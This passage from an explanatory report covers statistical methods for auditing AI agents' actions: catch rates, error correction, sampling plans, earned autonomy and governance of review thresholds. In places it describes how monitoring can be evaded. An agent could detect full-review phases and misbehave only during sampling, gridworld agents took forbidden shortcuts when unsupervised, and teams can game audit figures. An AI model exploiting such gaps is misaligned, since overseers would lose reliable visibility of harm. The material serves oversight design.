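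The number of planted cases matters for the same reason. If auditors catch 30 of 40, the catch rate is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 60% to 86%. But adding all 40 to one week's 300 audits would make about one in eight audited actions harmful, when the real figure is one in 160. Adding three a week keeps harmful actions rare in the audits, but collecting 40 results then takes about three months.

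A second way to measure the catch rate uses real actions. Two people review the same sample without seeing each other's verdicts, and the overlap between their finds shows how much each one misses. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, had two people separately check 80 conversations with an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. One flagged 15 as defective and the other nine, with eight in common. If both were right about everything they flagged and their misses were unrelated, the calculation would be:

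- The second reviewer caught 8 of the first one's 15, a catch rate of 53%.
- The first reviewer caught 8 of the second one's 9, a catch rate of 89%.
- The sample contained about 15 × 9 / 8 = 17 defective conversations, one more than the 16 that at least one of them flagged.

Calculating catch rates from a second review assumes that the two reviewers' misses are unrelated. If half of all harm is in scripts that neither reviewer opens, they can still agree closely on the other half, and both calculated catch rates will be twice the true ones. Planted cases avoid this problem because the organisation already knows they are harmful. Second reviews use real harm, which planted cases may not resemble, but they need plenty of it. A sample of 300 that contains two harmful actions gives almost no overlap from which to calculate catch rates.

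### Correcting for reviewer error

Once an organisation has estimated how often its auditors are wrong, it can work backwards from what they report to the true harm rate. Auditors flag some of the harmful actions and, by mistake, a few of the harmless ones:

reported rate = (true rate × catch rate) + ((1 − true rate) × false alarm rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan-Gladen formula, named after Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen, who published it in 1978:

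true rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate)

Suppose auditors catch 75% of harmful actions and wrongly flag 0.2% of harmless ones. In 1,200 audits they flag eight actions, a reported rate of 0.67%. The corrected rate is (0.67% − 0.2%) / (75% − 0.2%) = 0.62%, which matches the true rate. The correction is small because the misses and false alarms happen to nearly cancel out. After harm in band C triples, the same auditors flag about 16 actions. The reported rate doubles, but the corrected rate rises about two and a half times, which matches the true increase.

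Epidemiologists use this formula together with the weights for uneven selection. *From case counts to probability sampling* simulates a year of a pandemic, using the formula to correct for imperfect tests and the weights to correct for who gets sampled.

When harm is rare, the estimated harm rate depends heavily on the false alarm rate. If the auditors' actual false alarm rate were 0.7% instead of 0.2%, the same eight flags would give a harm rate slightly below zero. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used an AI judge to check whether recommended products and films existed in a catalogue. For films, three of the four corrected rates were negative because the estimate of the judge's false alarms relied on only three examples. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets its estimate to zero whenever the reported rate is below its classifier's false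 alarm rate of 3.2%, which is about five times the harm rate in the agent example.

A simple way around this is to have a second person check every flag. With eight flags in 1,200 audits, this takes little time and removes most false alarms, so the only correction left is to divide by the catch rate. If the second person confirms six flags, the confirmed rate is 0.5%, and dividing by a catch rate of 75% gives an estimate of 0.67%. The planted cases gave a range of 60% to 86% for the catch rate, so the estimate could be between 0.58% and 0.83%, before allowing for chance variation in the sample.

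The formula can't correct for a reviewer that flags nothing. In one batch of 100 conversations with the ordering agent, human review found 23 distinct defects, but the automated check that decided whether a conversation had failed passed all 100. Zhang and colleagues point out that no correction can turn zero flags into 23. The check missed the defects because the engineers had never connected it to the scores of an AI judge, which often did detect them.

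An old catch rate can also mislead if the agent has changed. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured how well AI judges told right answers from wrong ones by subtracting their rate of accepting wrong answers from their rate of accepting right ones. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.53 on one model's answers and 0.18 on another's. Assuming the same error rates for both models can make the better one appear worse with high confidence. An organisation should therefore measure its auditors' catch rate again, with new planted cases, whenever a new version of the agent works differently.

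But a change in how common harm is doesn't by itself require remeasuring the judge's error rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the formula stays accurate when the share of good and bad answers changes, as long as those two rates stay the same.

### Letting a model read everything

Human audits are expensive, and an AI judge can read all 9,800 unreviewed actions. Its verdicts alone would be biased, but a random sample of human reviews can measure the bias. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced a general method for combining the two. For a harm rate it comes down to:

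harm rate = judge's rate over all actions + average of (human verdict − judge's verdict) in the sample

Suppose the judge flags 46 of the 9,800 actions as harmful. People then review a random fifth of all the actions, or 1,960, including ones the judge did not flag. On average, they find four harmful actions that the judge missed and one harmless action that it flagged, so the judge's count for the sample is three too low. Each sampled action represents five actions, so the estimated total is 46 + (3 × 5) = 61 harmful actions.

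Even a terrible judge doesn't bias the estimate, but it does make the estimate less precise. Precision depends on how often people and the judge disagree. In the example, they disagree on 25 of the 9,800 actions, compared with 61 that are harmful, so the organisation needs about 40% as many human reviews as it would need for the same precision without the judge.

The saving disappears quickly when harm is rare. A judge that missed 20 harmful actions and wrongly flagged 60 harmless ones would disagree with people 80 times, and using its verdicts at full weight would make the estimate worse than ignoring the judge. Anthropic reported that its classifier missed 17% of overreaching actions and blocked 0.4% of ordinary ones. A judge with those error rates would reduce the number of human reviews by only about a fifth. A later version of the method, called PPI++, limits this problem by weighting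 the judge's contribution to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the judge is useless, its weight falls to about zero and the estimate depends almost entirely on the human sample.

Several recent studies use this approach to evaluate AI systems. Li and colleagues also combine the two kinds of label, in an extension of their test for unseen failures. An imperfect AI judge labels some of the outputs, so developers have fewer to check properly. For the limit to stay valid, every real failure must have some chance of a proper check, including failures the judge passes. If people checked only the outputs the judge flagged, they would have less work but would never find the failures it missed.

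The human sample must also come from the actions the organisation wants to know about. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference can be biased when the human labels come from a different mix of cases, such as last quarter's work. The Rogan-Gladen formula can remain valid when the mix changes, but *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found that prediction-powered inference is more precise when both methods are valid. Prediction-powered inference is therefore the better choice for a monthly audit with a fresh random sample.

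Most of these methods also assume a sampling plan fixed in advance. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) develops a version for ranking language models when earlier results influence which comparisons people see next. Without such an adjustment, an auditor who finds something odd and then searches for more cases like it should leave the cases found in that search out of the estimate.

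None of this corrects errors in the human verdicts. If people and the judge both miss something harmful that a script does, both will call it harmless, and the estimate will be too low.

### Where to look

A random sample of everything spends most of its effort on harmless actions, so it is tempting to look where harm seems likely. U.S. Bank did this when it tested cases just below its alert thresholds. In the agent example, that would mean auditing only band B. This is how many harmful actions 300 error-free audits would find on average under three plans:

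| Where the 300 audits go | Before the change | After harm in band C triples |
|---|---|---|
| All in band B | 6 | 6 |
| At random across both bands | 1.9 | 4.6 |
| 100 in band B and 200 in band C | 3 | 5 |

Auditing only band B finds three times as many harmful actions as a random sample at first, and is the quickest way to learn whether the threshold should move down a little. But it finds six a week both before and after the change, because nobody looks at band C. If an agent learned to write harmful commands so that they score low, this audit's results would stay the same or even look better.

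The third plan covers both bands, and the weights (8 for a find in band B and 45 for one in band C) keep the overall estimate unbiased. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026), written for Amazon, describes a method that also divides cases into groups, but samples more often within each group where a model's score suggests an error. On a set of handwritten digits where the model was wrong about 1% of the time, 100 labels chosen this way were about as informative as 900 random ones. The gain depends on the score, and on a small set of breast cancer data, sampling by score without the groups did slightly worse than choosing at random.

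*Active testing* methods use a model that needs little compute to decide which cases people should label. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) estimated how well language models classified short texts. They favoured texts that a second model predicted the first would get wrong, then reweighted the results because the excess of hard cases would have biased a plain average. This typically reduced the error of the estimate by 25% to 50% compared with labelling the same number of randomly chosen texts.

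When a model guides the sampling, estimates can be unreliable for the cases it rates as safe. Suppose a risk score sends 290 audits to band B and only ten to band C. Each harmful action found in band C then counts as 900 in the estimate. In about 95% of weeks, the auditors find none and the estimate for band C is zero. In the other weeks, it is 900 or more. The estimates average out to the correct 45 over many weeks, but no single week's estimate is close to that.

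Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* when they applied the earlier method to models that write out their answers. The guiding model was often confident about questions that the tested model got wrong, and the few such questions that were sampled dominated the estimate. They instead grouped questions by how much a smaller model's repeated answers differed in meaning, sampled at random within each group and gave the uncertain groups somewhat more labels. The estimate is unbiased for any grouping, provided every group gets at least one label, and the method needed 22.9% fewer labels on average than random sampling.

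Active testing depends on correct labels, and both studies used questions with answer keys. In one of Berrada and colleagues' tests, active testing did worse than random sampling because a strong guiding model kept selecting film reviews with wrong labels. Three-quarters of the 45 reviews on which the tested model seemed most wrong were mislabeled. Auditors of agents have no answer key, and one false alarm in band C under the third plan would add 45 harmful actions to the estimate. A second person should confirm any harmful action found in band C before anyone acts on the total.

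## How should review change as an agent gains autonomy?

An agent that does well usually gets more work and then new kinds of work, and both changes affect how much review it needs. If an organisation goes from 10,000 agent actions a week to a million, a harm rate that was once tolerable may mean thousands of damaged files. A good record on routine edits is also weak evidence that the agent will handle payments well.

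### The same harm rate at a hundred times the volume

Suppose the organisation wants to be 95% confident that fewer than 50 harmful actions go through each week. With 10,000 actions, it has to show that the harm rate is below 0.5%, which takes about 600 audits that find nothing. With 1,000,000 actions, it has to show that the rate is below 0.005%, which takes about 60,000. Both are 6% of the actions, because the volume cancels out:

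share to audit = 3 / number of harmful actions tolerated

An organisation that keeps auditing 600 actions as the agent grows gets a different result:

| Actions a week | Clean audits | Upper limit on harm rate | Upper limit on harmful actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 600 | 0.5% | 50 |
| 1,000,000 | 600 | 0.5% | 5,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 60,000 | 0.005% | 50 |

The fixed sample supports the same statement about the rate every week, while the amount of harm it could be missing grows a hundredfold.

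Even an audit of 6% of actions will often find a harmful one unless the true number of harmful actions is well below 50. If there are 11 in a week, about half of such audits will find at least one. If an audit finds exactly one, reviewers would need to audit about 9.5% of actions to support the same limit.

Dividing actions by stakes can greatly reduce the number of audits needed. Suppose 10,000 of the million actions are payments or messages to customers, and the other 990,000 are edits that version control can reverse. If the organisation tolerates up to 50 harmful actions in the first group and 5,000 in the second, it needs about 600 clean audits in each, or 1,200 instead of 60,000. The reduction comes entirely from accepting more minor harm, which is reasonable if 5,000 bad edits cost less to repair than 50 bad payments. This approach also depends on sorting actions by what they do. If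 an agent can move a payment into the low-stakes group by splitting it in two, the limit of 50 no longer holds.

### Setting audit rates by stakes

A sensible starting point is to treat actions differently according to how much damage they could do and whether anyone could repair it:

- For irreversible actions, such as deleting a database that has no backup, a person reviews every one before it takes effect.
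- For severe or unfamiliar actions, such as large payments or the first uses of a new tool, people audit a large share afterwards.
- For everything else, people audit a small share, which never falls to zero.

Factory inspectors make a similar distinction. Under ASTM's *Standard Practice for Single- and Multi-Level Continuous Sampling* (2011), a supplier may have to inspect every unit for critical defects, such as those likely to make a product dangerous. The standard also rules out several of its more lenient sampling plans for these defects.

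An organisation can set its minimum audit rate by estimating how many harmful actions would go undetected before an audit caught one. If auditors examine a random fraction f of actions and recognise every harmful one they see, the average is 1/f − 1. That is 19 harmful actions at an audit rate of 5%, 99 at 1% and 999 at 0.1%. The average does not depend on how rare harmful actions are, although rarer ones take longer to accumulate. An organisation that could not withstand 99 mistakes of a certain kind should therefore audit more than 1% of the actions that could cause them.

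Above that minimum, the organisation has to divide a limited number of audits between groups. The statistician Jerzy Neyman published a rule for this in 1934, now called Neyman allocation. It makes the estimated total as precise as possible by giving each group audits in proportion to

number of actions × standard deviation within the group

If each harmful action in a group costs S and a share p of actions is harmful, the standard deviation is S × √(p(1 − p)). Here is how the rule would divide 300 audits of an invented agent's week:

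| Group | Actions | Expected harm rate | Cost of each harmful action | Audits | Share audited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | 500 | 2% | 20 | 155 | 31% |
| Shared records | 1,500 | 1% | 5 | 83 | 5.5% |
| File edits | 8,000 | 0.5% | 1 | 62 | 0.8% |

For payments, the calculation is 500 × 20 × √(0.02 × 0.98) = 1,400. The results for the three groups add up to about 2,710, so payments get 52% of the audits. A plain random sample would need about 1,800 audits to estimate the total cost of harm with the same precision.

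The rule requires an estimate of each group's harm rate before the audits begin. If those estimates come from past overrides, a group that nobody reviewed may get no audits. The rule is also designed to estimate the total precisely rather than to detect change. With 62 file-edit audits a week, people would find a harmful edit about once every three weeks and could take a long time to notice that the harm rate had tripled. A minimum audit rate of 2% would raise file-edit audits to 160 a week and leave 140 for the other groups.

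### Letting the results set the rate

These rates still depend on someone's judgement of how risky the agent is. In 1943, Harold Dodge, a pioneer of statistical quality control, published a plan in which the inspection results set the rate. Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, describes the procedure, known as CSP-1:

1. Inspect every item until i in a row have passed.
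2. Then inspect only a fraction f, chosen so that the sample is unbiased.
3. As soon as an inspected item is defective, go back to inspecting everything.

If each item has the same independent chance p of being defective, the average fraction inspected is

f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − p)^i)

where (1 − p)^i is the chance that i items in a row are free of defects. Suppose an organisation applies the plan to an agent, with i = 200 and f = 5%. At a harm rate of 0.5%, it takes an average of 345 actions to get 200 harmless ones in a row. Sampling then lasts for 4,000 actions on average, of which people review 200, before they find a harmful one. They review 545 of every 4,345 actions, or 12.5%.

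| Harm rate before review | Share reviewed | Harm rate after review |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6% | 0.09% |
| 0.5% | 12.5% | 0.44% |
| 1% | 28% | 0.72% |
| 2% | 75% | 0.50% |
| 5% | almost 100% | under 0.01% |

Dodge's plan reviews a worse agent much more, so less harm remains after review when the agent's harm rate is 2% than when it is 1%. The harm rate after review peaks at about 0.76%, when the rate before review is about 1.25%. The plan therefore limits the long-run average harm rate after review, even if no one knows the agent's true rate in advance.

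That limit assumes that reviewers catch every harmful action they inspect. If they catch only a quarter, a true rate of 2% appears to be 0.5%, and the plan has them review 12.5% of actions instead of 75%. Missed harmful actions would thus lower the review rate, and about 1.94% of actions would still be harmful after review. ASTM's version partly addresses this by having a second inspector check a sample of the units that the first has passed during full inspection. Any defect the second inspector finds restarts the count.

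Dodge also assumed a stable process. Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that the plan guarantees a limit even without stability, but a higher one. In the worst case, every item is good during full inspection and bad during sampling. With i = 200 and f = 5%, each cycle would have 200 good actions followed by an average of 20 harmful ones, of which reviewers would catch only the last. The harm rate after review would be 19 out of 220, or 8.6%, more than eleven times the limit for a stable process.

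Hryniewicz notes that this case is one of an "evil demon" trying to outsmart the inspector, and that critics consider it hardly realistic. The case deserves more attention with AI agents, because simple agents in the gridworld experiment learned to take a forbidden shortcut only when their supervisor was away. An agent can tell which phase it is in if it has to wait for approval during full review but not during sampling. Reviewing actions after they take effect in both phases would hide the difference, at least for actions that people can reverse.

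ASTM allows these plans only where enough inspectors are available to start full inspection quickly, and production slows until full inspection can start. U.S. Bank instead set the number of alerts to match the staff it had. An organisation that adopts Dodge's plan must be willing to slow its agent after a harmful action, or reviewers will rush through the extra work.

Hryniewicz considers the return to full inspection after one defect to be the plan's weakest point, because it changes the workload so often. In 1951, Dodge and Mary Torrey proposed a variant, CSP-2, that returns to full inspection only if a second defect turns up soon after the first, but it gives less protection against a sudden decline in quality. Another variant, CSP-3, adds an inspection of the next four items after a defect.

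### Judging a day's work at a time

ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), the new edition of the standard known as ISO 2859-1, applies to batches. Inspectors take a sample from each batch and accept or reject the whole batch. For an agent, a batch might be one day's refunds. Inspection starts at a normal level and can become tightened or reduced, according to rules that SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)* sets out in a chart:

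| Change | Trigger |
|---|---|
| Normal to tightened | Two out of five or fewer consecutive batches fail |
| Tightened to normal | Five consecutive batches pass |
| Normal to reduced | A running score reaches at least 30 |
| Reduced to normal | One batch fails |
| Tightened to no more inspection by sampling | Five batches fail under tightened inspection |

The rules make review easier to increase than to reduce. ISO describes the switch to tightened inspection as automatic protection for the customer, but reduced inspection is an incentive that the responsible authority may choose to offer.

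These rules react more slowly than Dodge's, which return an agent to full review after auditors find one harmful action, but they are less likely to overreact to a single mistake. Suppose auditors check 60 of an agent's actions each day and count the day as failed if any of them is harmful. At a harm rate of 0.1%, about 6% of days fail, and two or more days fail in 3% of five-day periods. At 0.5%, 26% of days fail, and two or more days fail in 39% of five-day periods.

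The 2026 edition also lets inspectors skip some batches once the producer and the product have qualified, but they must choose those batches at random. For an agent, random skipping keeps oversight coverage intact because each day's work still has a known chance of review. Always skipping weekends would save as much work, but nobody would ever review what the agent did on those days.

ISO's rules are also easy to follow. In *Military Standard 105*, an account of the standard's American predecessor, Cook (2022) explains that manufacturers need objective procedures they can apply without a statistician. A custom design might need fewer audits, but simple published triggers make it easier to notice when someone has ignored them.

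### Why some reviews have to look unnecessary

All of these plans keep some review after the agent has earned trust. The apple-tasting problem, in which only one of two possible decisions reveals the outcome, helps explain why. Grant and Leslie's *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021) gives the example of a company that monitors card payments and must investigate a payment to learn immediately whether it is fraudulent.

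Suppose a review costs $1 and a harmful action that goes through costs $100, so review is worthwhile when more than 1% of actions are harmful. An agent starts a new type of task in which 3% are. Reviewers examine the first 100 actions and have about a 5% chance of finding no harmful ones. If they find none, and the organisation follows its best estimate and stops reviewing, it gets no new evidence and the estimate never changes. Over the next 10,000 actions, it loses about $30,000, whereas reviewing them all would have cost $10,000. Reviewing a random 1% would cost only $100 and find about three harmful actions on average. Each of those reviews looks unnecessary beforehand, but together they allow the organisation to discover that its estimate was wrong.

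Researchers judge methods for this problem by their regret, which is the number of extra mistakes they make compared with the best fixed rule chosen in hindsight. *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) studies the case where no rule fits the outcomes perfectly. If the set of possible rules is simple enough, a method can keep regret to roughly the square root of the number of decisions, but no method can guarantee much better. Average regret per decision therefore keeps falling as the learner gains experience, but total regret keeps growing.

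If some rule does fit perfectly, the difficulty depends on how common harm is. When all kinds of action except one are harmful, a learner can review everything and make at most one mistake. When only one of an unlimited number of kinds is harmful, the expected number of mistakes again grows with the square root. Letting the learner choose what to examine next doesn't prevent this growth in general. Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026), in *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, still found square-root regret with that choice when no rule fits perfectly.

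These results don't justify letting the audit rate shrink towards zero. An organisation that scaled its audits with the square root of volume might examine 100 of 10,000 actions and 1,000 of 1,000,000. The second rate is 0.1%, far below the 6% needed to rule out 50 harmful actions. Low regret means doing nearly as well as the best fixed rule, which may still let a lot of harm through. A fixed rule is also a poor benchmark when the agent changes.

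*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) turns the idea into a procedure for AI decisions. A person routinely reviews every decision whose confidence score is below a moving threshold, and spot-checks the rest with a small fixed probability. When a spot check finds an error, the threshold rises sharply, so people review more. When a routine review finds one, the threshold falls slightly. If the goal is for 10% of errors to escape review and the spot-check rate is 5%, an error found in a spot check moves the threshold 170 times as far as one found in a routine review, because it stands for many errors that nobody saw.

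Unlike Dodge's limit for a stable process, this guarantee holds even if the AI system changes its behaviour in response to earlier audits, but it's weak when errors are rare. In the earlier example, with 81 harmful actions a week, a spot-check rate of 5% and a step size of 0.05 for moving the threshold, the method guarantees after one week only that the expected share of errors escaping review is within 49 percentage points of the target. After a year, the guarantee narrows to within one point. Gibbs and colleagues assume that auditors correct every error they review. Their method controls the share of errors that escape, so the number that escape can still grow with the agent's workload.

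### Earning autonomy and starting again

Several recent proposals would let agents earn autonomy in steps. *The Agentic Company OS* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) proposes four levels. At the "autonomous-sampled" level, the agent acts alone and people spot-check its work, though sensitive actions still need approval. Each skill has its own level, and the agents can't edit the records that set it. Nobody has yet tested the design against alternatives, but rating each skill separately makes sense, and ISO likewise applies its rules separately to each production process. *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (2026) would let agents work independently on high-volume, low-risk tasks but require a person to approve and document every increase in autonomy.

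*SAFEFLOW* (2025), a protocol for controlling what agents may access, lowers an agent's trust level immediately after a violation and raises it only after sustained good behaviour. It estimates the probability that the agent will act responsibly and considers a promotion when the estimate passes a threshold such as 0.98. If the estimate starts at 50% with the usual uniform prior, 49 interactions without a violation are enough to pass that threshold, though the true violation rate could still be as high as 6%. The protocol requires more evidence for larger promotions. An organisation that uses such a score to reduce review should also calculate the upper limit on harm and compare it with what it can tolerate.

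An agent's record also loses much of its value when the agent changes. ASTM requires a return to full inspection if production stops for more than three operating days, or if innovation, retooling or a significant change in materials alters the process. For an agent, the equivalent events are:

- a new model, including an update by the supplier
- a change to the prompt or standing instructions
- a new tool or wider permissions
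- a new type of task, customer or data source

Even if 3,000 clean audits put the old version's harm rate below 0.1%, they don't establish that limit for the new version. A run of 200 harmless actions from the new version, enough to end full review in the Dodge example, would show only that its harm rate is below about 1.5%.

Returning every type of action to full review after each minor prompt edit would be expensive, and might tempt teams to leave edits unrecorded. The organisation can instead reset review only for the types of action that the edit could affect. It can also give the new version a random tenth of the work at first. If the agent takes 10,000 actions a week, reviewers would then check all 1,000 of the new version's actions. Comparing these with the old version's actions on similar tasks in the same week might reveal a large difference in harm.

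### Cost, delay, privacy and permanent damage

At five minutes each, 60,000 audits a week would take 5,000 hours, the work of 125 full-time reviewers. Few organisations will pay for that. The others can divide actions by stakes, use an AI judge to make each human audit more informative, or accept a looser limit. *Clarus* (2026), a design for networks of AI research agents, notes that audits also introduce delay and mistaken judgements, and recommends varying their intensity with risk.

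Delay is a stronger objection to approvals than to audits, because audits happen after the agent has acted. Audits can still prevent some harm if the organisation postpones when actions become final. For example, if payments leave the account after 24 hours and deleted files stay recoverable for 30 days, auditors have time to reverse the mistakes they find.

Privacy is harder to accommodate. In a random audit, a stranger may read a customer's medical details or an employee's messages when nobody suspects a problem. Removing names and account numbers helps, but an auditor may then be unable to tell that the agent sent one customer's records to another. Auditing only people who consent leaves out everyone else, who may use the agent differently. An organisation can limit the intrusion by using a small group of trained auditors, restricting what they can copy and recording who opened each case.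 If it decides some conversations are too private for anyone to read, it should count them as outside its oversight coverage.

A 5% audit does not reliably protect against permanent damage. It lets an average of 19 harmful actions through before it finds one, and the first could wipe the only copy of a database. Reviewing every irreversible action before it runs is safer, but only if reviewers recognise the danger, and Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. If 1% of a million weekly actions are irreversible, reviewers would have 10,000 to approve each week, which is likely to wear them out. It would be better to reduce that number first, by keeping backups and withholding permissions the agent rarely needs, so that reviewers can read the remaining requests carefully.

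## Who should be able to lower the review rate, and what must they report?

Sampling plans work only if the people who run them are willing to find harm. In many organisations, the team that runs an agent also pays for the reviews and decides how many to do. Suppose the manager of a refunds team has promised to halve the time staff spend on approvals. If the manager can also raise the review threshold, choose which refunds to audit and cancel the audit, they will tend to make each decision in a way that helps keep the promise, even if nobody means to hide anything.

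### One team with all the controls

A higher threshold immediately saves the manager's staff time. Any harm it lets through appears later, if anyone notices it, and often falls on customers or another department.

A team that controls the sample can distort the results even if every sample is random. The earlier weekly audit of 300 actions raised an alarm if it found five or more harmful ones. After harm in band C tripled, the chance of an alarm was about 49%. Suppose the team may draw a second sample when the first seems unrepresentative, and in practice does this only after an alarm. The alarm then stands only if both samples contain at least five harmful actions, and the chance of that is 24%.

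A team that can end the audit can prevent further findings without influencing the sample. U.S. Bank's compliance department stopped its below-threshold tests while they were still finding activity that the bank should have reported.

The usual remedy is separation of duties, in which no single person or team controls every step. The team that runs the agent could propose a higher threshold, but someone whose budget and bonus don't depend on the review rate would have to approve it. A separate group would draw the audit sample and write the planted test cases, and only senior management or the board could end the audit. Anyone should be able to increase review without permission, because unnecessary review mostly wastes time.

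This arrangement has drawbacks. Outsiders may understand the work less well, and a small company may have no separate audit group. Such a company could still have a script draw the sample from the log by a rule fixed in advance, or have two teams audit each other's agents, though the teams might be too lenient with each other.

Users and suppliers can lower the review rate, as well as managers. A user does it with each "always allow" rule, and a supplier can do it for every customer by changing a default setting. One way to limit this is to make permissions expire. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes how Tencent does this in its coding agent. A user's permission to edit files lasts for one session. Permission to run a shell command is permanent for that project or command, even though shell commands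 can do more damage. However, the agent may ask again if a later command looks suspicious.

### Safeguards from banking

Banking regulators have dealt with the same conflict of interest for longer. The Central Bank of the UAE (CBUAE) tells banks to limit access to the systems they use to monitor for money laundering (*2.6.2. Automated Transaction Monitoring*, 2021). Changes need approval from the compliance officer, the money laundering reporting officer or senior management. Banks should also document their thresholds and the assumptions behind them, test the system before and after implementation, and have it independently validated. Validation is partly meant to check that tools for reducing false alarms aren't also suppressing activity the bank should report.

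Before dropping band B in the earlier example, the organisation could have had careful reviewers re-examine 200 of the band's 800 weekly actions. Based on the override log, a sample of this size would contain one harmful action, but these reviewers would have found four on average. That would have shown that the band's override rate was low largely because the original reviewers had been missing harm. After the change, the careful reviewers could keep sampling the band to see whether harm was growing.

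A recorded reason is more useful if it includes a prediction, because an auditor can check a prediction such as "we expect fewer than eight harmful actions a week in band B" (the true number was 16). A reason like "too many false alarms" is hard to prove wrong. Predictions also help when people leave the real reason out of the record, as the employee who wrote U.S. Bank's minutes did.

The UAE guidance is weak on independence because it lets the same appointed employees design, operate and validate the system. Approval by a compliance officer might not have helped at U.S. Bank, because the compliance department was short of investigators. The US regulator's 2024 order against Bank of America adds a useful step by requiring the bank to tell its board when a threshold has let suspicious activity go unreviewed.

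### Figures to report beside the review rate

An organisation that reports a falling review rate should report five other figures with it. The example entries are for the invented agent after the organisation dropped band B. They also include 2,000 added sandbox commands that nobody can audit because the log doesn't record their contents.

| Figure | Example entry | Cause of a falling review rate that it helps to detect |
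|---|---|---|
| Unreviewed harm rate, with its interval | 0.67% (0.2% to 1.5%) | Safer behaviour if it falls on similar tasks, or harm in a form the check doesn't flag if it rises |
| Catch rate, with its interval | 75% (60% to 86%) | Harm in a new form, if reviewers miss planted examples of it |
| Coverage by level of stakes, with the number of actions | High: 100% of 500. Medium: 100% of 1,500. Low: 80% of 10,000 | Different tasks, if actions move between levels |
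| Time since each type of action was last audited | Payments: 2 days. Sandbox commands: never | Harm in a new form, by showing where nobody has looked |
| Every threshold change, with its date, reason and approver | 3 March: band B no longer reviewed | A raised threshold |

The first entry assumes that auditors confirmed six harmful actions in 1,200 audits over four weeks. That count is consistent with a long-run average of about two to 13. After correction for the catch rate, the 9,800 unreviewed actions could therefore include about 25 to 140 harmful ones a week. A manager who saw only the 0.67% estimate might treat a fall to 0.5% the next month as progress, but the interval is far too wide to show that. The estimate also leaves out the sandbox commands.

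The list of changes should include users' new permission rules and suppliers' updates.

These figures can become targets too. A team could raise its catch rate by planting obvious cases, or keep the audit dates recent by checking one easy action of each type. The audit group should therefore produce the figures, and the team that runs the agent should not be able to edit them.

### What current rules ask

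The EU AI Act's rule on human oversight (European Commission, *Article 14*) covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that rank job applicants, but would usually not cover a coding agent. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with measures that suit the risks and the system's autonomy. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it.

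Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't set a review rate, a sample size or a share of errors that reviewers must catch. It does require two competent people to separately confirm a match by a remote biometric identification system, such as one that recognises faces in a crowd, before anyone acts on it. This requirement doesn't apply to uses in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where the law considers it disproportionate.

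Under amendments the European Union adopted in 2026, the rule will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are generally covered only if their design later changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Organisations that use high-risk systems will also have to assign competent overseers, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Neither article requires a random audit, though the logs would make one possible.

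The Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks, has criticised measures that count alerts. Its *Statement on Effective Monitoring for Suspicious Activity, Part I* argues that alert volumes and the ratio of alerts to suspicious activity reports measure how much information banks provide, not how useful it is. It cites figures from Germany, where the financial intelligence unit received 337,186 reports and forwarded only 15.3% of them to law enforcement. According to feedback on the forwarded reports, 95% of the resulting cases had closed without prosecution. A bank could therefore have an excellent ratio of alerts to reports even if nobody uses its reports.

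The statement suggests looking for missed cases among reports that began elsewhere, such as with a referral from branch staff. This takes little effort, but it finds only what somebody noticed. In a footnote, the group also advises banks to regularly test the kinds of monitoring they have dropped, to confirm that no material risk remains. That comes close to auditing unreviewed actions, but the advice doesn't include a random sample and isn't binding.

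The group also doubts that testing slightly below a threshold, such as 10% lower, will improve detection much. U.S. Bank is a counterexample, since more than a third of the cases it tested in that range led to a report. But the group is right that such tests are unlikely to find new kinds of crime.

Banks have an interest in lighter rules, and some of the group's requests would make thresholds harder to check. It wants regulators to reject parallel running, in which a bank runs its old and new monitoring systems side by side during a change. Parallel running can be expensive, but it shows exactly which alerts the new system drops. An organisation with an AI agent can often make the same comparison cheaply by running its old rules on the agent's logged actions.

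Six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), published by the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD). It recommends that system designers or operators, and never the agent, decide when an action needs human approval. That prevents the agent from lowering its own review rate, but the operator may have the conflict of interest described above. The guidance uses "separation of duties" to mean dividing roles between agents, such as one that reads data and one that acts.

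ASD also recommends regularly testing whether an agent can bypass human review, and running audits that combine human review with automated log analysis. It gives priority to incidents in which a safeguard was triggered or a reviewer denied an action. These incidents are a sensible place to start, but a safeguard or reviewer has already caught all of them.

IMDA goes further on checking the reviewers and recommends tracking how often they override the agent and how quickly they respond, because few overrides or fast responses may be signs of rubber-stamping. Both signs are ambiguous, as the hospital studies showed, and a target for overrides could lead reviewers to reject harmless actions. The framework also suggests that a change to an agent's autonomy may need a full governance review, while a small prompt change may need only a light one.

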